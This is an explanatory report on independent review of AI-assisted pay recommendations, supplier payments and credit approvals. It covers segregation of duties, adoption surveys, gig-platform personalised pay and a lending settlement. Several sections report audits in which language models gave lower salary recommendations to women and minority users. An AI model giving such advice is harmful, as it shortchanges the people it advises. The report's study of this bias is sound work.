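# Independent challenge before commitment in AI-assisted pay and financial approval decisions

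## Pay recommendations, financial approvals and the point of commitment

Independent challenge before commitment is a safeguard for AI-assisted decisions about money. Someone who did not produce a proposed pay figure or payment looks for faults in it and can stop it while doing so is still easy. Banks and accounting departments had versions of this practice long before AI. AI has changed the supply of proposals, since software can produce in a minute a salary figure, credit decision or ready-to-send payment that an analyst or clerk used to work out by hand.

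A pay recommendation is a suggested amount of pay for a particular person or piece of work. It may be a starting salary, an annual raise, a bonus, or the payment for a single task, such as the sum a delivery platform offers a driver for one trip. A financial approval is permission for an organisation to pay out money or take on an obligation to pay. Examples include a bank granting a loan, a finance department paying an invoice, and a manager signing off a colleague's spending request.

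Both kinds of decision involve the same three roles. The proposer is the AI system, or the person using it, that puts forward the figure or the approval. The reviewer, who had no part in producing the proposal, examines it before it takes effect. The decision-maker has the authority to adopt, change or refuse it. Commitment is the point after which the decision binds the organisation or moves money, so undoing it takes a new action. In a small firm one person may hold several of these roles, which causes much of the difficulty with independent challenge.

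### A raise and a supplier payment

Suppose an employee earns $60,000 a year. In early March her employer's pay software combines her last performance rating, the market rate for her job and the department's budget, and suggests a raise of 3%, or $1,800 a year. This suggestion is the proposal. A 3% raise is ordinary. Manning, writing in HRO Today, reported a median salary increase budget of 3% across major markets, from a June 2026 survey by the consultancy Korn Ferry. An analyst in the pay team, who did not run the software and does not answer to the employee's manager, then reviews the proposal. He checks whether the job title is current, whether the rating covers the whole year and what colleagues in the same job earn, and he can send the figure back. The head of department then adopts the 3%. On 20 March the manager tells the employee and hands her a letter. The effect is an extra $150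 a month before tax, which first reaches her bank account on 30 April.

The employer here commits on 20 March, almost six weeks before any money moves. Until then, a correction takes a few keystrokes. Afterwards, it requires a second decision, a second letter, an awkward conversation and perhaps the employee's consent. The announcement's legal force depends on the contract and the country. A British employer generally cannot cut agreed pay without the employee's agreement, while many American employers can lower pay for future work if they give notice. In either country, the employee may already have turned down another job because of the letter.

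Payroll has its own, later point of no return. In *Payroll pulse*, an article on the website of the software vendor Thomson Reuters, Wood places it at the release of the ACH file, the batch of instructions that sends wages through the main US network for bank transfers. Before release, Wood recommends parallel runs, limits on how far a total may vary, and reconciliation to control totals. Release is not strictly irreversible, since US payment rules let an employer reverse some mistaken entries, such as duplicates, within a few days. But the reversal is a new instruction and may fail if the account is empty. The payroll checks are also narrower than the March review. They can catch a clerk's typing error, such as $68,100 for $61,800, but they come too late for anyone to question whether 3% was the right raise.

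The second case moves faster. A supplier emails an invoice for $20,000. An AI agent reads the invoice, matches it to the purchase order and delivery note, takes the supplier's bank details from the company's files and sets up a payment. The agent is software built on a large language model (LLM), a system trained on text that can write, answer questions and carry out tasks. The proposal consists of the payee, account, amount and date, along with the supporting documents. An accounts clerk who did not write the agent's instructions reviews the proposal by opening the original documents and comparing the bank account with a record that the agent cannot edit. The commitment occurs when the treasurer releases the payment to the bank. If anyone alters the account number after the clerk's check but before the release, the treasurer releases a different payment from the one the clerk approved.

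A supplier payment may take effect within seconds on an instant payment network, or in a day or two on a slower one. To reverse it, the company must ask its bank to recall the money or ask the supplier to refund it, and both depend heavily on whoever now holds the funds. The payment has no equivalent of the six weeks between the employee's letter and her first larger payslip.

But the company had already committed to paying for the goods, if they arrived as described, when a manager signed the purchase order. The clerk can stop a payment to the wrong account or for the wrong amount, but she cannot undo the purchase. Similarly, a bank is committed once it signs a loan agreement, before it pays out any money. An organisation that wants a check to be fully effective therefore has to find the earliest act that binds it, which is often a letter or a signature well before the bank transfer.

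### Independent challenge and its neighbours

Independent challenge is the critical examination of a proposal, before commitment, by a reviewer who has no stake in it and has the power to stop it. Confirming that a form is complete does not meet this definition, nor does a review by someone who can comment on the proposal but not block it. US bank supervisors use a related term, effective challenge, for critical analysis of models by people with expertise, independence and organisational standing.

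"Human in the loop" means only that a person takes part somewhere in the process. That person may be the proposer, so the phrase doesn't imply independent challenge, though people often use it as if it did. An early example is an IBM system that SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, described in 2019. The system recommended salary increases ranging from high to none and left the final decision to each manager. An IBM vice president said that fewer than 5% of managers had disagreed with the recommendations. That percentage alone doesn't show whether the tool was excellent or managers just clicked "accept". SHRM's account mentions no second person who reviewed the resulting decisions.

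An appeal is started by the person the decision affects, usually after commitment. Appeals help an employee who thinks her 3% raise is too low or a borrower whom a bank has turned down, but they rarely catch errors that benefit the affected person. An employee has little reason to appeal against an 8% raise that a clerk entered by mistake, and a supplier has little reason to complain that the agent paid it twice. The affected person also has to know that something went wrong, and an employee who cannot see her colleagues' pay often does not.

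Auditors may be more independent than any reviewer inside the workflow, but they typically examine a sample of past decisions. They can discover that a department has been paying invoices without purchase orders for a year. Their findings change next year's payments, but by then the $20,000 has already been paid.

Model validation comes closest to independent challenge in its timing, because specialists often do it before anyone uses the system. They test whether the pay or credit model performs acceptably across many cases. A model can pass and still produce the wrong recommendation for one employee, for instance because the HR database lists a job she left in November. The analyst in the pay team, unlike the validators, examines that single recommendation.

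### Maker-checker and segregation of duties

Finance departments already have a routine that resembles independent challenge, called maker-checker or the four-eyes principle. One person prepares a transaction and another must approve it. Payment software commonly enforces this by preventing the user account that created a payment from approving it.

Maker-checker is one application of segregation of duties, the broader accounting rule that no single person should control a transaction from beginning to end. In the textbook version, one person approves a transaction, another holds the money or goods, and a third records the transaction in the books. Many firms also separate reconciliation, the comparison of the books with the bank statement. The rule guards against concealment as much as against error. A cashier who also keeps the ledger can take money and write a false entry to hide the theft.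 If a colleague keeps the ledger, the theft appears as a gap between the cash and the books, and the cashier needs an accomplice to hide it. Auditors were writing about this arrangement as "internal check" by the late nineteenth century. They wanted each clerk's ordinary work to check another's, partly because they could then rely on the system instead of re-examining every entry.

In the supplier case, segregation means that whoever can edit bank details in the supplier file cannot release payments. A company can lose this protection unintentionally if its IT staff give an AI agent the access rights of every employee whose work it takes over. The protection also fails, less visibly, when the agent has its own login and the employee who wrote its instructions approves whatever it prepares. The payment software registers two users and releases the money, although one person is responsible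 for both the preparation and the approval.

Maker-checker also guarantees less than independent challenge, even when two different people are involved. It requires the check to happen before commitment and gives the checker a veto, but it does not ensure that the checker looks at the evidence or has nothing to gain from approving quickly. A checker who reports to the maker, or who has three hundred payments to clear before the bank's cut-off time, still satisfies the rule as the software applies it.

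### How far organisations use AI in these decisions

Official use of AI in pay is still modest. Mercer (2026), a consultancy, surveyed just under 450 US companies in February and found that 16% used AI in planning, designing or managing compensation, mainly to compare their pay with the market. More than half were exploring it. HR Dive reported in April that 57% of respondents to a February survey by Korn Ferry had not started experimenting with AI in "total rewards", meaning pay and benefits.

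Korn Ferry's June survey only appears to contradict this. Manning reports that 74% of organisations use AI to navigate reward strategy, but that wording is very broad, and Manning adds that most of this use is basic administration. Korn Ferry's *Global Total Rewards Pulse Survey* (2026), which covered 5,512 organisations in 135 countries, also places most of them at an early stage. The difference between the two percentages should not be read as four months of explosive growth.

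*HR Professionals Cautious About Using AI Tools for Pay Benchmarking* (Ervine, 2026) reports a survey by the pay-data company Payscale in which 8% of respondents had personally used AI in the previous six months to recommend pay increases, compared with 19% who had used it for market pricing. Jamie Eisner, an attorney at Offit Kurman, described a similar pattern to HR Dive, saying that employers do not generally ask LLMs for a specific dollar figure and more often use AI to shape the data and assumptions behind one.

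Managers may be adopting AI on their own initiative well ahead of their HR departments. The Washington Post's *Can you trust AI with your next pay raise?* (2026) cited a poll from the previous June by the careers site ResumeBuilder, in which more than 60% of managers said they used general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT to inform decisions about their staff. Over half of those managers, or at least about three in ten overall, used the tools to help determine raises, promotions or layoffs. Around 20% of the managers who used AI this way often let it decide without human input. These are self-reports to a company with an interest in the subject, so they deserve some caution. If they are even roughly right, a review built into the official pay software will miss many AI proposals, because managers will enter the chatbot's number as their own.

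Some employers explicitly restrict how managers use AI in evaluation and pay decisions. JPMorgan lets supervisors use an internal chatbot to help write performance reviews but, according to Carrier Management (2025), forbids them to use AI to assign performance scores or make pay or promotion decisions. Bloomberg Government's *How to Use AI for Annual Job Reviews While Reducing Bias Risks* (2025) describes the same guidelines and mentions scores and promotions, but not pay. The University of North Carolina at Charlotte's *What Not to Do When Using AI for Employee Evaluations* (2026) similarly advises its managers not to rely on AI to determine ratings or decisions.

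Such rules require a person to decide the final figure but don't restrict what informs that decision. Lauren Hicks, a lawyer who represents employers, told Bloomberg Government that a flaw in an evaluation carries into every decision based on it, including bonuses. A JPMorgan supervisor who follows the rule exactly may still set a bonus after rereading a paragraph the chatbot drafted.

Workday, which sells HR software, told The Washington Post that a person has the final say and remains accountable. Syndio, whose agent recommends salary offers to hiring managers, said that the agent explains each recommendation. Both companies were describing their own products, and neither promised a reviewer separate from the manager who asked for the recommendation.

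Lenders and finance departments have gone further. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) drew on 352 financial firms, alongside AI vendors and regulators. It found that 54% of firms were piloting or deploying AI in credit risk and underwriting, the work of judging whether to lend and on what terms, though much of this was still at the pilot stage. Some 52% were piloting or deploying AI agents for any purpose. The European Banking Authority's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) reported that 92% of EU banks were deploying AI. It lists creditworthiness assessment among the uses but gives no separate figure for it, so the 92% figure doesn't show how many banks use AI in lending.

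Gartner (2025) found that 37% of finance departments that had implemented AI used it to automate accounts payable, which handles suppliers' invoices. Staff to check that work are becoming scarcer. The Hackett Group (2026), a consultancy, projected that finance workloads would rise 3.2% in 2026 while headcount fell.

Medius' *Financial Census 2026* (2026) provides rare data on approval rules, but Medius sells accounts payable software and gives no sample size alongside its results. It reports that 90% of finance teams require human approval for AI decisions, and that 45% often act on AI recommendations without human intervention. Both figures can be true if the requirement covers only some decisions, and Medius elsewhere refers to "certain" decisions. But 46% said their approval thresholds were understood and not formally documented, which leaves clerks to guess which of an AI agent's payments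 need their approval.

Medius also asked who would be responsible if AI caused a financial loss. The answers split almost evenly among the technology team, the finance leader and the employee who acted on the recommendation. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found a similar disagreement, with 38% of regulators but only 18% of financial firms saying they would place primary responsibility on the regulated institution.

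## How AI pay recommendations go wrong

The analyst who reviewed the 3% raise could catch errors in the employee's file, such as an outdated job title or a rating that covered only half the year. Pay software can also recommend the wrong amount when everything in the file is correct, because its rule for calculating pay repeats an old inequality or gives equally qualified people different amounts. The analyst will struggle to catch these errors, since the file contains nothing to correct.

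### Past pay and its proxies

Many pay tools predict a new person's salary from past salaries. A developer supplies records of past employees, including their jobs, experience, ratings and salaries, and the software adjusts a formula until its estimates match those salaries as closely as possible. This works well if the past salaries were fair. But if a company paid male analysts $62,000 and equally experienced, equally rated female analysts $59,000, the formula that best fits those records gives women $3,000 less, and a developer who tests it against the same records will find it very accurate.

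Deleting the column that records sex only partly helps, because other columns may act as proxies by carrying some of the same information. Career breaks are a likely proxy because women take more of them, often to care for children. If the company's records contain many women who took a break and few men who did, a formula without the sex column will attribute part of the $3,000 to the break. A father who spent two years at home then loses money as well. Because the losses no longer match employees' sex exactly, they are harder to find.

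An employer may have good reason to pay for experience, and someone who took a two-year break has two years less of it. A formula that counts years worked already includes this difference, so any further deduction for the break needs its own justification, such as evidence that people who return from a break perform worse in that particular job.

Basing offers on previous salary causes a similar problem. Suppose two candidates earned $50,000 and $55,000 for the same work at other firms, and a tool recommends 10% above the last salary. It will suggest $55,000 and $60,500, so the gap grows from $5,000 to $5,500 even though the new employer applied the same rule to both. In an article by WorldatWork, an association for pay professionals, its vice president Marta Turba warns that even an employer with sound processes inherits inequalities this way, because earlier employers shaped the pay histories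 of its new staff.

Simpler faults in a company's records also feed into the formula. Turba lists employees hired into the wrong role, promoted too late or demoted without a change in pay. Nancy Romanyshyn of Syndio, a pay software company, describes an employer that offers outside hires the market rate but caps raises for employees promoted into the same job. With a 10% cap, an employee earning $60,000 would be promoted to $66,000 and might work alongside a new hire earning $72,000. Software that applies both rules will reproduce this gap faster and in more departments.

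In the same article, Sara Hillenmeyer of Payscale argues for using these tools anyway, because fixing the biases of millions of decision-makers is much harder than improving a single model. Payscale sells such a tool, but the argument is reasonable. A pay team can run a formula on thousands of invented employees in an afternoon and see whom it underpays, which it cannot do with its managers. But this advantage depends on somebody running the test. If nobody does, one fault can affect every employee the formula covers. WorldatWork also mentions an IBM study in which 74% of organisations had taken no steps to reduce bias in the AI tools they had adopted.

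### What the salary audits found

A general-purpose LLM has no demographic column to delete. It learned from a large body of text, and a name or pronoun alone may shift its answer. Researchers test for this by sending the same question many times and changing only the name, pronoun or self-description. If the recommended salaries differ by more than chance would explain, the change in wording must be responsible. Economists had earlier used this method to test human employers, sending them identical résumés under different names.

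For *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues told four models that the user was, for example, female, Hispanic or a refugee, and asked what salary the user should request for a junior or senior post in Denver. They covered five fields and repeated each question 30 times. Of 400 comparisons between groups, 111 (27.8%) showed a statistically significant difference; chance alone would produce about 20 at the usual 5% threshold. The models often recommended substantially lower salaries for women than for men. The questions were rather artificial, though, since few people state their sex and then ask for a single dollar figure.

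Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) ran a much larger test in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*. They based the questions in their first study on how mid-level and senior professionals had used an AI negotiation coach in executive courses. Each candidate was a marketing manager, IT manager or management consultant, aged 35 or 45, who stated their gender. Across 6,000 queries, candidates who said they were men received recommendations $2,408 higher on average (95% confidence interval $2,097 to $2,720). The recommendations were higher for men in all six combinations of job and age.

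In their second study, Born and colleagues signalled gender through first names and pronouns instead of stating it explicitly. They registered their hypotheses beforehand and ran 80,000 queries, 20,000 for each of four models. Every model recommended higher pay for men, but the gap varied about tenfold. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the widest gap, at $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B the narrowest, at $1,594. The pooled average of $5,820 is of little practical use to a company that uses one model, because that model's own gap matters more. The researchers also put more weight on the consistent direction of the gap.

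The advice also differed on terms other than salary. When the four models ranked 25 terms a candidate might negotiate, they placed remote work and parental leave higher for women, and company shares, relocation help and severance pay higher for men. A reviewer who compares only base salaries would not notice that one candidate never asked for shares. Born and colleagues consider whether the models are predicting what women prefer on average, but argue that applying a group average to someone who has revealed no preference is still discrimination. The explanation also fits remote work better than salary, since few people want less pay for the same job on the same terms.

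In an April 2026 study, *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo told each model that it was a hiring manager and gave it 120 real résumés, varying the names or pronouns. In separate queries, they asked how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire the candidate, and what total compensation to offer. The models rated women as more qualified and were about 14% more likely to hire them, but all except GPT-4 and Gemini offered them less money.

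Across all industries the gap was under three cents on the dollar. On a $60,000 salary, three cents on the dollar is $1,800, as much as the whole annual raise in the earlier example. The widest gap, 11 cents, came from Mistral's model on consulting jobs when the prompt said to evaluate everyone fairly. Gerszberg and colleagues found that neither this instruction nor a request for reasons reliably reduced bias. However, their work began as a 2024 master's thesis, and companies have since replaced all the models in it with much more capable ones.

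*RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on 39,150 questions from Indian technology workers about starting salaries, annual raises, counter-offers and freelance prices. The questions were in English and in Hinglish, the everyday mixture of Hindi and English. They used 87 descriptions of the person, covering caste, religion, region, gender, disability and type of settlement. When only the description changed, answers differed by 20.2% on average, ranging from 8.1% for Gemini 3 Flash to 37.9% for the Indian model Sarvam 105B.

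Nair and colleagues calculate this percentage by dividing the difference between two answers by their average. They ignore which answer is higher, so raises of 9% and 11% count as a 20% difference whoever gets the larger one. A model that answers erratically will therefore show large gaps even if it favours nobody. To distinguish erratic answers from favouritism, the researchers also measured how consistently each model ranked the groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. DeepSeek V3.2 and Sarvam 105B had the largest gaps and the least consistent rankings, at roughly 0.11 to 0.12. Claude Opus 4.7 had smaller gaps, 12% on average, but the most consistent ranking, at 0.27 in English and 0.34 in Hinglish. Smaller but more consistent gaps may be worse for an employer, because they add up over a career, while erratic errors partly cancel out.

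The direction of the bias varies too. In the Indian study, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave women less than the average for all genders, while Kimi K2.5 gave men less. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) added the same salary question to the end of real chatbot conversations, so that the user's identity showed mainly through what they had written earlier. The models recommended lower starting salaries to non-White users than to White ones, and Llama 3 recommended higher salaries to women than to men. The largest of these average differences was only a little over $400. Still, the result suggests that removing names from a file will not remove every clue to an employee's identity, particularly if the file contains their self-assessment.

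The five audits covered the following models.

| Audit | Who needs the salary figure | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Sorokovikova and colleagues | Job applicant | Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen 2.5 Plus |
| Kearney and colleagues | Job applicant | Llama 3 70B, Qwen3 32B |
| Gerszberg and colleagues | Hiring manager | LLaMA 2 (7B, 13B, 70B), Mistral, Gemini, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 |
| Nair and colleagues | Technology worker, graduate or freelancer | Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GLM 5.1, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Kimi K2.5, Sarvam 105B |
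| Born and colleagues, second study | Job candidate | GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B |

### Whether the audits apply to employers

Four of the five audits measured advice to workers about what to ask for or expect. An employer's pay system instead recommends what to pay, usually with much more information. Born and colleagues deliberately gave the models little information about each candidate, so the recommendations could vary widely. A pay tool normally has a job grade and a salary band. If the band runs from $58,000 to $64,000 and the tool stays within it, its recommendations for two people in that grade can differ by up to $6,000, but not by $15,915.

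Advice changes someone's pay only if the candidate follows it and the employer agrees to the figure. None of these audits measured either step. The advice does reach employers, however. Nair and colleagues cite a 2025 Payscale survey in which 18% of employees used AI assistants for information about pay, and 70% of employers saw more staff using AI to form their salary expectations. If women ask for less because they followed a chatbot's advice, an employer who grants reasonable requests will pay them less without having used any AI.

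The inference is stronger for managers who consult a chatbot privately, as many told ResumeBuilder they do. A manager who types "What raise should I give Emily?" with two lines about her work gives the chatbot little context and a name that signals gender, which is close to the conditions of an audit. The manager also sees only the recommendation for Emily, and would have to ask again about a Greg with the same description to discover a difference.

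Of the five studies, the one by Gerszberg and colleagues is the closest to the employer's side of the decision. It shows that older models could offer women less even when told to act as the employer. But the researchers supplied bare résumés and no pay bands, and they tested the models without the software and rules that a company builds around them. The study therefore gives an employer a reason to test its own system, but it is a poor guide to what that test will find. The employer is also in the best position to run the test. As Born and colleagues point out, it typically has the data to compare what it offers men and women, while a candidate cannot see the advice that an otherwise identical person received.

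### The effect of seeing a figure first

A wrong recommendation can do harm even when the manager rejects it, because people who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay too close to that number. Psychologists call this anchoring. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a numbered wheel in front of their subjects and then asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25% among people who had seen the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who had seen it stop at 65.

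Suppose a manager would have offered a new analyst $66,000, but the pay tool shows $62,000 before she has settled on a number. She thinks this is low and offers $64,000. The system logs an override, meaning a human decision that departs from the recommendation, and anyone reading the log will conclude that she used her own judgement. Yet her offer is still $2,000 lower than it would have been, which is half of the tool's $4,000 error. A count of overrides, like the figure of under 5% that IBM gave for its managers, is therefore a poor measure of how far a tool has moved pay. The colleague who reviews the offer starts from $64,000 and may never learn that $66,000 was a possibility.

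A salary recommendation usually carries some information, unlike the number from the wheel of fortune. A manager who moves towards a good recommendation improves her decision, so anchoring is harmful only to the extent that the figure is wrong. Nair and colleagues rely on the anchoring research to argue that biased salary figures would change what people ask for and accept, but they tested models, not people. Their work leaves open how large the effect is on managers who set pay with these tools.

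### How a small gap grows and stays hidden

The $2,408 gap from the first study by Born and colleagues is about 4% of a $60,000 salary. Suppose a man and a woman accept starting salaries that differ by exactly this amount, stay with the same employer for 30 years and each get a 3% raise every year. The gap grows by 3% a year as well. It is $2,408 in the first year, about $3,140 in the tenth and about $5,670 in the thirtieth. The total is

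$2,408 × (1.03³⁰ − 1) / 0.03 ≈ $114,600,

or about $115,000. This sum is undiscounted, which means that it counts a dollar in the thirtieth year the same as a dollar today. Discounting future pay at 3% a year would cancel out the raises and leave 30 × $2,408, or about $72,000. With the gaps from the second study, the undiscounted total would run from about $76,000 for Llama 3.3 70B to about $757,000 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These are illustrations and not forecasts. People change jobs, and a candidate may ignore the advice or bargain away the difference.

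Every raise in this example is equal, so a reviewer who looks at the woman's raise in the twelfth year will see 3%, the same as the man's, and correctly find nothing wrong with it. The mistake was in the starting salary, and the best time to catch it was before the employer sent the offer.

A bias in the raises themselves is no easier to see one case at a time. Suppose the software recommends an average raise of 3.1% for men and 2.9% for equally good women. The difference is $120 a year on a $60,000 salary. Individual raises also vary for legitimate reasons, say with a standard deviation of one percentage point, so plenty of men get 2.9% or less. The analyst who sees a woman's 2.9% has no reason to send it back. He could carefully examine every raise in the company this way and approve them all without noticing the bias.

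The bias appears only in averages. If each group contains *n* people and raises have a standard deviation *s*, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of *s*√(2/*n*). With 25 men and 25 women, that is 0.28 percentage points, which is larger than the bias of 0.2. With 1,000 of each, it is about 0.045, less than a quarter of the bias. The company would need roughly 400 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias at the usual significance threshold. If the company employs 5,000 women, the bias costs them about $600,000 a year in total. Emilio Castilla, who found unequal raises at one large firm, also had to compare large numbers of employees.

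The larger gaps in the chatbot audits are easy to miss for the same reason. Born and colleagues report effects of between 0.14 and 0.56 standard deviations for target salaries in their second study. If the figures follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen man's recommendation would be higher than a randomly chosen woman's in about 54 to 65 cases out of 100. An anecdote in either direction, or a reviewer's memory of the last few files, therefore proves very little.

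### Pay set person by person

Some work platforms have no common rate of pay, unlike salaried jobs, where colleagues share a pay band. Veena Dubal, a law professor, calls this "algorithmic wage discrimination", which she describes in LPE Project's *The House Always Wins* as the use of detailed data to produce unpredictable, variable and personalised pay. Shops do something similar to customers when they charge each person as much as he or she will pay.

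Suppose a platform has learned that one driver usually accepts $9 for a short trip and another usually refuses anything under $12. It can offer the same trip to the first for $9 and to the second for $12. Neither driver sees the other's offer, and there is no set rate they can use to show they were underpaid. Popular Information's *How companies are using AI to pay workers as little as possible* reports Dubal's finding that algorithms may offer less to workers who are more likely to accept, or who will keep working until they reach a daily target. One driver suspected that the app had held back rides when he was one trip short of a $100 bonus, but nobody had measured whether it did. Uber disputed Dubal's findings.

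Uber describes its method differently. In The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022), a company representative said that upfront fares depend on base fares, the expected length and duration of the trip, demand at the destination and surge pricing, none of which is information about the driver. The representative did not explain how the algorithm combines these factors.

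The most detailed evidence on what drivers earned comes from Britain. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers, who had used their data protection rights to obtain their own records. Uber used to take a fixed share of each fare, most recently 25%. In early 2023 it began to introduce dynamic pricing, which varies the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately, based on location, time, the chance of a cancellation and factors that Uber does not disclose.

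Drivers' average pay fell from £22.20 an hour in the year before the change to £19.06 in the year after, adjusted for inflation and before costs such as fuel. The hours include all the time a driver spent logged in and available, as a British employment tribunal ruled they should. On Uber's narrower definition, which leaves out waiting between jobs, pay fell by only 3%, from £37.01 to £35.91. Most of the fall therefore came from longer unpaid waits.

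Of the 114 drivers whose records covered both years in full, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. The two groups had earned similar amounts before it, and Binns and colleagues found no clear difference in their hours or experience that would explain why their pay diverged. Pay also became harder to predict. A statistical model built on 2021 trips explained about 84% of the variation in pay for 2022 trips, but one built on 2022 trips predicted pay for 2023 trips far worse than guessing the average would have. By 2024 the previous year's data predicted pay well again, so the new system had a pattern that drivers might in time learn, though some had taken years to work out the old one.

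The drivers in the study volunteered through Worker Info Exchange, a group that campaigns for gig workers, so they may have had more complaints than most of Uber's 100,000 British drivers. Binns and colleagues state that they cannot separate the effect of dynamic pricing from the effects of changes in passenger demand, traffic or the number of drivers. Their results also do not show that Uber used a driver's own past behaviour to set that driver's pay.

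Kala (2025), in *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, uses American data to estimate how Uber's new pay system affected drivers' pay. Uber introduced the system to drivers at different times from 2022, so Kala can compare drivers already on it with those not yet on it. Kala finds lower average earnings per trip, more personalised pay and more inequality between drivers, along with some gains in efficiency. The results are preliminary, so the fall in earnings is tentative, though it is consistent with the British study.

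Particle News' *Study Finds Uber Dynamic Pricing Cuts Drivers' Pay Despite Higher Fares* reports that Uber disputes the British figures and says its commission is stable. Binns and colleagues' findings support this for the mean, which was still 25% of the fare after the change. But the median had risen to 29%, and Uber's share of individual trips ranged from over half the fare to below zero, where Uber paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Uber tended to take a larger share of the more expensive trips, so its revenue after drivers' pay rose 38% per hour of driving compared with 2020 to early 2022, even though its mean share was stable.

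In the United States, the business academic Len Sherman put Uber's share at 40% by late 2023. Uber called this finding "wildly and historically misleading", according to San Francisco Public Press' *Drivers Protest Uber's Black Box Fare System*. Gridwise (2026), a company that sells data on gig work, reports that American ride-hailing drivers' gross hourly pay rose 4.1% between December 2024 and December 2025, while customer prices rose 9.6% and platform fees per trip rose 33.2%. These figures cover the whole market, so they cannot be used to isolate the effect of personalised pay.

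A reviewer cannot check this kind of pay the way the analyst checked the 3% raise. The platform makes an offer, the driver has seconds to accept it, and acceptance commits the platform. Nobody could have examined 1.5 million trips one at a time, and the offer for any single trip would have looked plausible. The platform can make a real choice only earlier, when it decides which data the pricing rule may use and how much two drivers' pay for the same trip may differ. An independent reviewer would have to challenge the rule at that stage, using test results from thousands of simulated trips. Workers other than drivers may soon need this review too, since Popular Information cites a report that algorithmic pay-setting is spreading to customer service and health care.

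## How AI-assisted credit and payment approvals go wrong

A pay figure can be wrong by any amount, but an approval decision is wrong only when an organisation approves a request it should have refused or refuses one it should have approved. Whether anyone notices the error depends on which kind it is and on whether the decision concerned a loan or a payment.

### Wrongful approval and wrongful refusal

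A borrower whose bank turns her down for a loan seldom learns what a correct decision would have been. US law entitles her to specific reasons, but she cannot learn from a reason such as "debt too high" whether the bank approved someone else with the same debt.

The bank also has little information about whether its refusals were correct. Suppose it approves 800 of 1,000 applicants and 40 of them default. It can study the 40 defaults, but it never finds out how many of the 200 refused applicants would have repaid. If it trains its next model on the 800 loans it made, the training set has no repayment data on the people it refused. Some lenders reduce this problem by approving a small random sample of borderline applicants, or by buying data on how refused applicants repaid other lenders.

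A default shows up in the bank's records, usually months after the loan is approved, but it does not prove that the approval was a mistake. A bank that makes 100 loans, each with a 5% risk of default, should expect about five defaults even if it judged every application perfectly.

Wrongly refused payments come to light sooner than wrongly approved ones, because a supplier whose valid invoice goes unpaid will call. A supplier who is paid twice may say nothing, and if the money went to a thief's account, the real supplier complains only when the invoice is overdue, perhaps 30 days later. Reconciling the ledger with the bank statement can miss these errors, because a $20,000 invoice paid twice appears as two payments in both records. The company finds the duplicate only when somebody compares the ledger with the supplier's own statement, or notices that the company has paid $40,000 for a $20,000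 order.

### How a model turns an application into a recommendation

Most credit models estimate the probability that a borrower will default. *CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) describes a research prototype that shows the usual steps. The system takes 18 facts about the loan and the borrower, such as income, existing debt, recent missed payments and the loan's interest rate. A formula converts these facts into a raw score. It was fitted to about 1.1 million loans made by the American online lender Lending Club between 2007 and 2016. Calibration then adjusts the scores so that, for example, about 20% of borrowers with an estimated risk of 20% default. If the adjusted probability is 23% or more, the system predicts a default. It then shows a human reviewer which facts raised or lowered the estimate, along with the relevant lending policy, and leaves the decision to the reviewer.

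The right cut-off depends on what each kind of error costs. If a lender gains *G* on a loan that the borrower repays and loses *L* on a default, it breaks even at the probability *p* for which (1 − *p*)*G* = *pL*, so

*p* = *G* / (*G* + *L*).

A lender that gains $1,500 or loses $5,000 breaks even at 1,500 / 6,500, or about 23%, the same cut-off as in Tiwari's system.

Tiwari tested the system on 56,311 loans from 2018, of which 15.75% ended in default, and reports an accuracy of 65.4% and an F1 score of 0.371. These figures imply roughly the following counts.

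| Prediction | Borrower repaid | Borrower defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment | 31,100 | 3,100 |
| Default | 16,300 | 5,700 |

Approving everyone would have been accurate for 84% of these loans, so accuracy is a poor guide to whether a credit model is useful. If the lender in the example had refused everyone in the bottom row, it would have avoided about $29 million in losses and given up about $25 million in profit. It would have made more money overall, even though roughly three in four of those applicants would have repaid.

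Most of those 16,300 refusals would be wrong only in hindsight. A reviewer who sees an application before commitment cannot know who will repay, but she can catch a refusal that was wrong on the evidence, for instance because the system misread a bank statement or the lender approved another applicant with the same finances. Tiwari's default probabilities also differed from actual default rates by about six percentage points on average, even after calibration, which is enough to move many applicants across a cut-off of 23%.

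Unequal treatment can enter at each step. An input may act as a proxy for race or sex, as career breaks can in pay models. Two of the 18 inputs to Tiwari's model are the interest rate and risk grade that Lending Club had already assigned, so if the lender had overcharged one group, the model would treat the overcharge as a sign of risk. The records also cover only the loans that Lending Club chose to make. Fixed rules applied before the model and human overrides after it can add to the unequal treatment.

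### The Earnest settlement

A Massachusetts case involves several of these problems at one company. On 10 July 2025, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) that Earnest, a student loan company, would pay $2.5 million to resolve allegations about its lending. Earnest denies the allegations and settled without admitting them. The settlement agreement, the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, gives the details.

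Earnest's automated process generally had three stages. The first two used fixed "knockout rules" and quick scores to remove some applicants. The third used a risk score to recommend whether to lend and at what interest rate. Until June 2023, one knockout rule refused anyone without at least a green card, which gives permanent residence in the United States. The rule applied before applicants completed a full application, so Earnest refused them without assessing whether they could repay.

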